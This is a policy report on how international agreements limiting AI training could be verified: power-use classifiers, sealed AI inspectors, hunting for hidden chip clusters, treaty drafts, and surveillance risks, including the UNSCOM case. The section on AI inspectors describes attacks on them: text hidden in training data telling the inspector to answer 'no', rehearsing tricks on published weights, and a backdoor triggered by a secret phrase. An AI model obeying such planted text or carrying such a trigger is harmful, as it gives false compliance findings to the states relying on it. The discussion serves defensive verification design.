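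Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that classifying jobs by their power use would be difficult against a state, though easier if inspectors could briefly see the code and record known jobs. The newer experiments make the method look more promising, but only a few researchers devised the disguises, and a government could put far more effort into devising them.

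Even a perfect classifier would not detect a second, undeclared training run in a cluster where one had been declared, because it would label both as training. Ansari also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computation is inference, used to produce answers.

### How a good classifier accuses the innocent

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else. Suppose an inspecting body used it once on each of 10,000 cloud customers who said they were not training models, and ten of them were lying.

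| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 customers secretly training | 10 | 0 |
| 9,990 innocent customers | 306 | 9,684 |

About 97 per cent of the flagged customers would be innocent, even though 97 per cent of the same classifier's alarms in the experiment were correct. The results differ because more than half of the experimental runs were training, compared with one customer in 1,000 here.

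The body could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, though it would then miss more cheaters. It could also test the flagged customers again. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, only about nine innocent customers would remain under suspicion. But a scientific program that the first test mistook for training would probably fool a similar test again, so the second test should use different evidence, such as recomputing part of the work.

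### An inspector that forgets

Reading secret material is a more ambitious use of AI. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the neutral third party between people who don't trust each other. This would matter most if states added rules about the content of training, since the example agreement limits only the size of training.

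Suppose they banned training on detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Inspectors would want to know: "Does this training data contain material from the forbidden category?" The check could work like this:

1. Approval. Both sides approve an AI model and the exact wording of the question, including a definition of the category. They allow three answers: yes, no and unclear.
2. Loading. The company brings its data into the trusted cluster, where computers compare it with the hashes that the company handed over during the run.
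3. Reading. The model examines the data with no connection to the outside world.
4. Answer. A short conventional program checks that the output is one of the three permitted words and blocks anything else. It releases the answer at a fixed time, because a delay could also carry information.
5. Erasure. The operators wipe the memory. Shumailov and colleagues note that H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee this, so the operators may have to cut the power as well.

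Reading all the data could take a lot of computation, about a third as much as the training run if the inspecting model were as large as the trained one. Reading a random sample would take less. If one document in 10,000 were forbidden, a sample of 46,000 documents would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one forbidden document. But if a company had hidden 200 dangerous documents among a billion, a sample of that size would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them.

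A small model could instead read everything and pass suspicious documents to a larger one. Even if it wrongly flagged only one document in 100,000, it would pass on 10,000 harmless ones, and the larger model would have to clear them all before an honest company received a "no".

The states would also have to agree on what happens when a finding is "unclear". If nothing happened, a cheater would try to make its data hard to classify. Rinberg, in *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, suggests an appeals process for mistaken findings, in which the company submits further evidence to the same sealed system. A public log would record rejected appeals, so others could see if a company kept trying new explanations until one worked.

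A human inspector could answer the same question but would remember the rest of the data. *A system overview* describes CIVET, which nuclear specialists developed for a similar problem. It analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result. CIVET performs a fixed analysis of sensor data, but an AI model could answer questions that require reading and judgement while also showing inspectors only the result.

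A cryptographic proof would need an exact mathematical claim to prove. It could show that the approved model processed the committed data and returned "no", but not that "no" was the right answer, because the forbidden category has no mathematical definition. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-drafted assessment of whether an employee is fit for work, which requires a doctor's judgement to check.

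The amount of computing that proofs require is a problem here too. *A system overview* cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a fairly small language model had processed 2,048 word fragments. At that rate, the chip would need about 12 years to prove that the model had processed a billion fragments.

### What short answers give away

Even a one-word answer reveals something. Choosing among n possible answers conveys at most log₂(n) bits, so an answer of yes, no or unclear conveys at most about 1.6 bits. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) allows four answers (true, false, unsure and error), so each answer conveys at most 2 bits. With a limit of 40 questions, a session can leak at most 80 bits.

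This strongly protects the model's weights. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it 80 bits at a time would take 100 billion sessions. Shorter secrets are less safe. An inspector could extract a 256-bit cryptographic key in seven sessions of 40 questions by asking whether each bit was a 1. The limit therefore has to apply to the total across all sessions.

A company would refuse to approve a question about its keys, but inspectors could also learn too much by repeating an innocent question. If they could choose which part of the data the model read, they could ask about one half, then half of whichever part contained the forbidden material, and so on. With twenty questions, they could find a single document among a million. To prevent this, both sides would have to approve the selection of data as well as the question.

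*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses how accurate answers can together reveal a lot of information, and warns that ending an exchange early also reveals something. A company that stopped the check whenever one subject came up would draw attention to that subject. Some secrets can be revealed by a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a rival has started using a particular training method.

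### Trials so far

Rowstron, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested an AI auditor on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The auditor answered questions such as whether the code implemented the system described in the paper. It also examined deliberately mismatched code and correctly distinguished it from matching code. The prototype sent its requests to commercial AI models outside the protected system, so the trial was a better test of the auditor's judgement than of its ability to keep information secret.

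Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran models inside enclaves, protected areas of a processor that shut out the rest of the machine. They found that an enclave alone was not enough, because a model's answers could reveal secrets it had read. They trained the models to resist quoting secrets and added a filter that rewrote suspicious answers. After that, very little leaked, and the models' performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. The design assumes that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and the researchers did not consider attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

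Rinberg has also released a working prototype whose enclave runs only a plan that both parties have signed. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents another prototype, which runs safety tests without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

Rival states would probably want more protection than a commercial enclave provides. *A system overview* proposes three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. An answer would leave the building only if all three clusters produced it. This would protect against a corrupted machine, but if the AI model itself was flawed, all three would make the same mistake.

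### Who trains the inspector?

An AI inspector might be biased, for example by spotting forbidden material more reliably in English than in Chinese. The two sides could measure this by planting matching documents in both languages and comparing how many it found, but they could not prove that it would treat all other material equally. Shumailov and colleagues accept that an AI intermediary offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, because its guarantees depend on a model's behavior rather than a mathematical proof.

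A company could also try to manipulate the inspector by hiding text in the data that tells it to answer "no". Rowstron sees no way to keep such text out, since the model has to read the files to judge them. His system instead keeps a signed record that ties each answer to the files the model read, so the company can't later deny what it submitted. That deters cheating only if someone examines the files. Erasing the model's memory at least prevents a successful trick from affecting later checks.

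Publishing the inspector's weights would let both sides study it, but Rinberg points out that a cheater could then practise on an identical copy until a trick worked. A reader commenting on Rinberg's proposal suggests using five unpublished models from five countries and releasing only the majority's answer. If a trick fooled each model one time in ten, and the models' failures were unrelated, it would fool at least three of them less than 1 per cent of the time. Models trained on similar text probably share weaknesses, so the real protection would be weaker.

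The hardest problem is a model with a hidden flaw from its training. Its maker might have taught it to answer "no" whenever it saw a secret phrase, or it might have acquired aims that nobody intended. Restricting its output limits what it can leak, but its answer could still be false. Planted test documents would expose general incompetence, though probably not a reaction to one secret phrase. *A system overview* lists detecting such backdoors as an open research question.

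Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could check compliance with complex rules without disclosing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably. Until then, inspectors would have good reason to treat a finding of a violation as grounds for an appeal or a closer look, and a finding of no violation as one piece of evidence among several.

### Better analysis also finds more secrets

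Daley objects that as AI gets better at finding forbidden training runs, it will also get better at drawing other conclusions from the same data. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what future systems could extract from data its rival has stored.

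In Daley's account, these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement within the rival state use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks increase the fear of spying, so a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

Research supports the concern about unintended disclosure. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A probe that a state accepted as a way to detect training might eventually reveal much more.

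The same study also suggests a partial remedy. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier worked almost as well when the researchers cut that rate by a factor of 256. Inspectors could build an instrument that never records the finer detail. Daley calls for this kind of separation, which he terms "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do the same against a hostile state.

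A sealed AI inspector would avoid part of the problem because it would leave no stored copy of the secret data for a future system to analyse. But its answers would remain, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and purchasing records. An agreement also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from sources it does not cover.

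## Can undeclared computing be found without general surveillance?

Recomputation, network taps and sealed devices can only check the sites that a state has declared. A government that wanted to cheat could train its model on undeclared chips elsewhere. Investigators would then have to search for those chips, and the search would be more or less intrusive depending mostly on how small a cluster they were looking for. The 30,000 chips in the example agreement draw about as much electricity as a small town, so investigators could look for a second cluster of that size among a fairly short list of industrial sites. If 30 chips were enough to matter, they would have to search ordinary offices and warehouses too, and would need powers over almost everyone.

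### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three tasks for inspectors: controlling the chips they know about, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They then ask what would happen to each task if a violation needed fewer and fewer chips.

The first two tasks would cost more but remain possible. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, and if every other method failed, they could have a site switched off and check that it stayed off. New chips come from very few factories, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If tracking new chips failed, governments could halt production. Governments have no such last resort for hidden chips, because they can't switch off a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the third task to fail first.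 They considered only technical feasibility, so legal and political obstacles might stop the other two sooner.

Sales records and company reports already show much about who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to small companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could form 33 clusters the size of the one in the example. This is a rough upper limit on hidden computing and doesn't show that anyone is hiding a cluster.

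Inspectors can know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. It covers only sites that are large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so inspectors with access to private records should be able to locate a much larger share.

### Looking for heat and electricity

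A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling equipment would look far too large for a building that size. Only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100, satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

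Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for a limit near 10 MW is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In Clymer's test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and a program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

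Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and cold stores also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for the number of known data centres of each size. The last column shows how long a cluster running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take to match the example run of 10^26 operations.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Known data centres at least this large | Time to match the example run |
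|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 79 years |

If one team could visit 100 sites a year, 14 teams could make yearly visits to every known data centre above 10 MW. Visiting all those above 0.1 MW might take 300 teams, and even they would miss a cluster in a building that nobody had listed as a data centre. The United States alone has millions of businesses with a load of around 0.1 MW.

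Detection currently works fairly well for the example agreement, because a single cluster too small to find would need years to match the declared run. Inspectors can therefore leave small sites alone. However, these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the example cluster, though they think the largest sites would be difficult to conceal.

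Investigators can find more hidden sites by combining methods. If satellite images would reveal 70 per cent of them and purchase records would independently reveal 70 per cent, only 9 per cent would escape both. In practice, more would escape, because a state that hid a site from one method would try to hide it from the other. Baker and colleagues add two sources of evidence that intrude little on private life. Suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment keep records of their customers, and inspectors could compare declared buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

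### How long 10,000 chips will remain the right number

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement halves every h months, it falls tenfold in log₂(10) × h, or about 3.3h, months.

Estimates of h vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares estimates from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, which range from 6 to 8 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task), estimates much faster progress. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level on an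 index of abilities with the least computing, and finds that the computing required halves about every two months.

| Yearly improvement | h | From 10,000 chips to 1,000 | From 30,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, low) | 12 months | 40 months | 11 years |
| 3-fold (typical of the three estimates) | 7.6 months | 25 months | 7 years |
| 6-fold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, high) | 4.6 months | 15 months | 4 years |
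| 60-fold (MIRI) | 2 months | 7 months | 2 years |

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips in December 2026 would need only 1,000 in early 2029. Satellites can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but probably not one of 1,000.

More efficient chips shorten the time further. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the electricity needed for a given ability tenfold in about 18 months. But a cheater would need new chips to benefit from their greater efficiency, so good tracking of new production would largely remove that advantage.

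The trend may also be weaker for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25 operations. Averages taken from the largest models may therefore overstate the gains available with 100 chips. MIRI's estimate is more relevant here because it tracks the least computing needed to repeat an earlier achievement, but its author chose the weights for the different ability levels by judgement.

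The same progress makes a fixed threshold for declared runs outdated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that states would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same danger, and that the approach would probably fail eventually, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows how far off that point is, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise it only after passing it.

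### Training spread over many sites

A cheater might also split a large training run among many small clusters. This used to be impractical because the chips constantly exchange corrections, over connections thousands of times faster than an ordinary internet line. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then share a compressed summary of the changes.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models how large a training run could get if every site stayed below 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration limit proposed. A run of 10^24 operations would need about $1.6 million of hardware, and one of 10^25 about $31 million. Matching the example run would take $3.8 billion of hardware at thousands of sites, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a well-designed central run a fifth the size.

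The largest published run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the example run. The projections for 10^26 therefore extend well beyond any experiment, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale. They also depend on the cheater having as much good training data as it wants and being able to keep the operation secret for up to two years. The projections for smaller runs are more reliable. Distributed training already threatens an agreement with a threshold of 10^24 operations but poses little risk yet to one with a threshold of 10^26.

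Ansari compares the practice to splitting a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit, and notes that a developer could also do it by renting from several cloud companies. Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic in this debate, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the methods keep improving.

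Monitoring internet traffic would affect the most people but would probably be one of the least useful countermeasures, since a skilled developer could evade it. Rahman rates chip tracking, whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work, and limits on both the memory and speed of unregistered clusters much more highly. The memory limit works because each site needs enough memory to hold a large model. Rahman's assessment differs from Mueller's argument, which suggests that the alternative to failure is to watch the whole internet.

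### A draft treaty with a very low threshold

A draft treaty from MIRI shows how an agreement can widen as its threshold falls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the example run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and the data.

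Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could be monitored where they are, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues allow two years for the rest, and concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

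National authorities would do most of the searching within their own borders, using compulsory declarations, sales records, interviews with the people who build data centres, and undercover operations against smugglers. International inspectors would check their work and might also visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use as much power as large data centres. Much of this resembles customs and police work, but it would reach universities, small companies and anyone who sells used chips.

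The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues reason that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls threefold too, until home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and call the idea "certainly not morally desirable". They would therefore stop the progress that creates the problem by restricting work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on distributed training and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

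Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some companies. The treaty's technical body could change the thresholds and which research is forbidden, unless a member of the executive council vetoed the change.

The draft agreement fails the four tests of a narrow mandate. Inspectors would see training data and code, the rules would cover individual scientists, officials could refuse permission for a run, and the scope could change without each member ratifying an amendment. Much of this breadth comes from the draft's aim. An agreement to halt progress has to account for small clusters and new ideas, while the example agreement only requires states to declare very large runs. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to ban runs above a threshold, which ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Inspectors could ignore small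 clusters for several years longer with a threshold at the upper end of that range than with one at the lower end.

### Would a secret project stay too small to matter?

Even with all these powers, inspectors would miss some chips. In a MIRI essay answering the objection that states would cheat, the author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored. The author thinks this would probably be too few to cause serious concern, though it is hard to know in advance. The hidden stock should also shrink as chips wear out. Experts are scarce too. Leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and the author guesses that if the best 500 stopped work, progress in training methods would slow to about a third of its current rate.

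At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the range, would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. In a year they could perform 1.3 × 10^26, more than the example run, and 500,000 could perform 50 times as much. The hidden chips might be scattered among many owners, which would make them harder to use together, but a government that controlled even 10,000 could train a model far above the limit. The argument that a secret project would stay small therefore depends on the restrictions on research and on somebody noticing.

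The essay acknowledges that the research restrictions are still weak. MIRI did not yet have a good working definition of the research it wanted to restrict. Limiting chips would not be an adequate substitute, because about two-thirds of recent innovations in one early study needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. The plan to watch a few hundred experts also assumes that people do the research. The essay acknowledges that AI systems might take over much of it, and by July 2026 the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" believed that companies might be close to that point.

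One reader asked how the agreement would stop a drug cartel, which has money, distrusts governments and could recruit researchers whose work had become illegal. The author compared this to keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. Governments would crack down on smuggling, and few people have the necessary skills. The author added that chips would not flood the black market, because they would still be legal for running existing models, but still called the problem non-trivial. Unlike a government, which could set chips aside before the agreement began, a cartel would at least have to buy them in secret.

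Barnett also points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models fill about one terabyte, and a developer has no way to prove that it has deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to worry about even very small clusters. Searching for large hidden clusters is therefore useful mainly before such a model exists.

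### Narrower ways to limit evasion

Tracking new chips is the most promising alternative to a wider search, because inspectors would watch a few factories and follow the chips to declared buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if this worked, investigators would have to find hidden chips only once, when a state joined, since no new chips could reach secret sites.

The tracking would have to be very accurate. Computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. If 1 per cent of that shipment went missing, the loss would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the example cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which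 suggests that present controls fall far short of the accuracy needed.

Old chips wearing out would not solve the problem by itself either. Suppose that half of a hidden stock failed every three years, while training methods improved threefold each year. After three years, the surviving half could do as much as 13 times what the whole stock could at the start. Delays in starting an agreement therefore make the problem worse, because every untracked chip sold before then may add to the hidden stock.

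Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss without anyone having to watch the public. Under the MIRI draft, people could report anonymously, any contract that forbade them to speak would be void, and states would have to offer asylum to them and their families. If 500 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99 per cent. With 50 people it would be 39 per cent, and with 10 it would be 10 per cent. A government would choose loyal staff, so the real chances could be lower.

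Inspectors would still need to check reports of undeclared computing. The MIRI draft would give them access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, but allow at most 20 such visits a year in each country. The verification body in the example agreement could use a similar quota, although it would have to request each visit and record any refusal. A quota keeps inspectors from using vague suspicions to visit a rival's military bases. It would also force them to save their visits for well-supported reports, as the quotas discussed in 1963 would have done.

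States could also accept that some evasion will succeed. How much they can tolerate depends on what the agreement forbids. The example agreement bans no training, so a small secret training run would keep a state's work private but give it little advantage over its rivals. Under an agreement to halt training, the same run might produce the world's most capable model.

A halt would also give cheaters more time. Rahman's rule of thumb is that a training run is too long if someone could start later, with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. At present, that limits useful runs to about four and a half months. If an agreement slowed progress in practice as much as MIRI hopes, the limit would rise to about two years, and a patient cheater could do more with the same hidden chips. The strictest agreement therefore needs the most thorough search. A looser one can ignore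 small clusters, but it also lets declared models become more dangerous.

The remaining option is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harmful uses of AI. Scher and colleagues support this but consider it insufficient. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. With others, such as cyberattacks, defenders might eventually win but suffer great damage first. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, though they are judging inventions that don't yet exist.

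Their objection is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone. Still, better protection against cyberattacks and epidemics would reduce the harm from a secretly trained model even if inspectors never found the cluster, and it would not require searching anyone's premises. It would do much less to reassure a government that mainly fears a rival is secretly gaining an advantage.

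## Could the monitoring become a tool of general surveillance?

Records that show whether a state is keeping an AI agreement would also be useful to people with other aims. A rival government could use them to choose targets or copy research. Staff of the verification body could sell them. A government could demand the same records at home to watch its own companies and citizens. What any of them could learn depends on which records exist, who holds them and what the holder may do with them.

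### What the records could reveal

| Record | What it would show inspectors | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a run | Where the cluster is and how much it will compute | The address of a military target, the likely date of a new model, the company's efficiency |
| Power and chip activity | Whether the site is training a model | How often experiments run or fail, and when military work surges |
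| Traffic in and out of the site | Whether a second model left the building | How many customers the company has and when they are active, or what they write if someone reads the contents |
| Cloud companies' customer lists | Who rents enough chips for a large run | Unannounced projects, government clients |
| Training data, code and weights | Whether the declared run took place | The model itself, and any personal details in its data |
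| Register of chips | Whether chips have gone missing | A country's total AI capacity and where it is growing |

Even a basic declaration reveals a trade secret: how efficiently the company uses its chips. In the example agreement, 30,000 chips running at full speed for 100 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The declared total is 10^26, so any reader can work out that the company reaches nearly 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed. The state could hide this figure by promising only that the run will stay below some ceiling, but inspectors need it to judge whether the chips had time for a secret run.

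Revealing a data centre's location to a rival also cannot be undone. This matters little for a commercial cluster that satellites can find anyway, but a lot for a military one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data centre could have no outside network connection and release only minimal signed statements. The rival would then learn almost nothing about the work inside, though it would still know which building to watch or bomb.

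Someone who can compare simple measurements can also learn more from them. GovAI notes that data-centre operators already know how many chips of each type a customer uses and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The traffic helps show what a cluster is doing, because one serving customers needs constant traffic, while one training a model usually reads data stored on site. Each operator sees this only for its own customers, but a verification body with the same figures for every large cluster could follow the whole industry's research plans.

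The example agreement covers training, but it could still give inspectors a reason to look at private conversations. If a company says it was using its undeclared chips to answer customers' questions, the most convincing proof is the customers' traffic. To avoid this, the agreement would have to require inspectors to accept less revealing evidence, such as traffic volumes or a sealed check of random samples.

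### Three groups with different opportunities

A rival state would mostly want military and commercial secrets, and it might get them by placing its own people in the inspectorate or tampering with the equipment. This danger is central to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security.

Employees of the verification body could misuse their legitimate access for private gain. An inspector who learned that a company had begun the largest training run in history could buy its shares before the news came out. Many inspectors would probably also come from the AI industry and return to it, taking what they had learned with them.

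A government could watch its own citizens without infiltrating anything, by passing a law that requires cloud companies to keep records for the agreement and then letting the police search them. GovAI thinks identity checks would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers if they applied only to direct buyers of large amounts of computing. Applying the same checks to everyone who rents even a single chip would produce a list that includes students, journalists and small businesses.

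### A device whose owner can say no

Aarne and Petrie offer the strongest defence against the charge of surveillance. They write that flexHEG devices would allow only "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". The chips' user would always know which claim they were verifying, and could refuse if, for example, the demand was illegal. A wiretap, by contrast, collects everything and lets the listener decide later what to look for.

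This protects well against secret spying if the device does only what its published design says, but less well against open pressure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a device that only verifies cannot make anyone use it, so other states would have to threaten those who stopped verifying, perhaps by refusing to sell them chips. The right to refuse a question gives very little protection if refusing brings the same penalty as breaking the agreement.

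Even without a penalty, refusal looks suspicious when honest operators seldom refuse. Suppose inspectors question 1,000 operators, ten of whom are cheating, and nine of the ten refuse to answer. If 2 per cent of the honest operators also refuse, about a third of those refusing are cheating, but if 20 per cent of the honest operators refuse, the share falls to about 4 per cent. A right to refuse therefore protects people best when honest operators use it routinely. An agreement could encourage this by listing acceptable grounds for refusal and offering another form of proof, such as a visit or a recomputation.

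The right to refuse also belongs only to whoever controls the chips. A state can refuse the verification body's requests, but a company has much less freedom to refuse its own government, which could make answering such requests a condition of running a data centre and forbid the company to tell its customers. The customers have no say, because someone typing a question into a chatbot does not control the chip that processes it and would never see the inspectors' request.

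The guarantee processor sees all the chip's traffic and accepts firmware updates, which Petrie and Aarne count as an advantage, so collecting other kinds of information might not require new hardware. With different firmware, a device that counts operations might report whether a chip had processed a particular phrase. If both blocs had to sign every update, either could block such a change. But a government that required a domestic version of the device, with itself as the only signer, could make the change alone.

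Aarne and Petrie would also supplement the device with a chip register, inspections and cameras. They expect intelligence agencies to watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that might point to a secret project. Because the researchers would not know they were being watched and could not refuse, "deliberate verification" fairly describes the guarantee processor but not the whole system.

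### Hidden antennas in Iraq

Function creep means using a system for purposes beyond the one people accepted it for. The best-known example in arms control comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM also monitored sites that could make new ones. The Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* describes a system with some 150 cameras, fully operational from late 1994. Part of the system, with 30 cameras at seven sites, worked remotely, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000).

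Iraq kept moving evidence before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began listening to the security units that were hiding it. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) dates this operation to February 1996. The United States supplied eavesdropping equipment, and inspectors in Baghdad used it to hear radio, mobile phone and walkie-talkie conversations. Scott Ritter, who led UNSCOM's work against Iraqi concealment, said the inspectors ran the operation until the United States took it over in April 1998. By July the system was largely automatic, and American agencies could listen from elsewhere. Ritter said that by the time he resigned in August, the agencies had never briefed UNSCOM on what they heard. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, called the claim that he had handed over the operation "completely false".

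The US government confirmed that it installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It reportedly gave Butler and his American deputy the material about weapons and kept the rest, which American officials called a by-product because the services that guarded the weapons also guarded the regime. Newspapers reported that this material helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Lynch found it unclear whether this was so, although the bombs hit the headquarters of several organisations the inspectors had studied.

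A second allegation concerned the camera system. On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed the cameras' pictures to Baghdad. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, unlike in the earlier operation, UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post said the spying lasted three years and that at least two other technicians on the camera system worked for the CIA. The White House would not comment on whether the United States had hidden the spying from UNSCOM.

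In January, before the report about the antennas, Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said that Annan had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind" of improper help to American intelligence. In the same statement, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), the spokesman acknowledged that neither Annan nor his staff could see classified American intelligence. The public case for the hidden antennas rested on a newspaper's unnamed sources, while the United States had confirmed the radio interception.

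A panel reporting to the UN Security Council on 27 March 1999 recommended rules that would have made both operations harder. It said governments could give intelligence to the inspectors, but the relationship should be "one-way only", and the inspectors should serve no purpose beyond the Council's resolutions. It also said the UN should employ more of the inspectors directly, bind all of them with enforceable contracts, and buy its monitoring equipment independently. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the recommendations were partly the inspectors' own view of what they needed. Iraq had already stopped all inspections when the panel reported, and Nextgov reported that none had resumed by August 2000.

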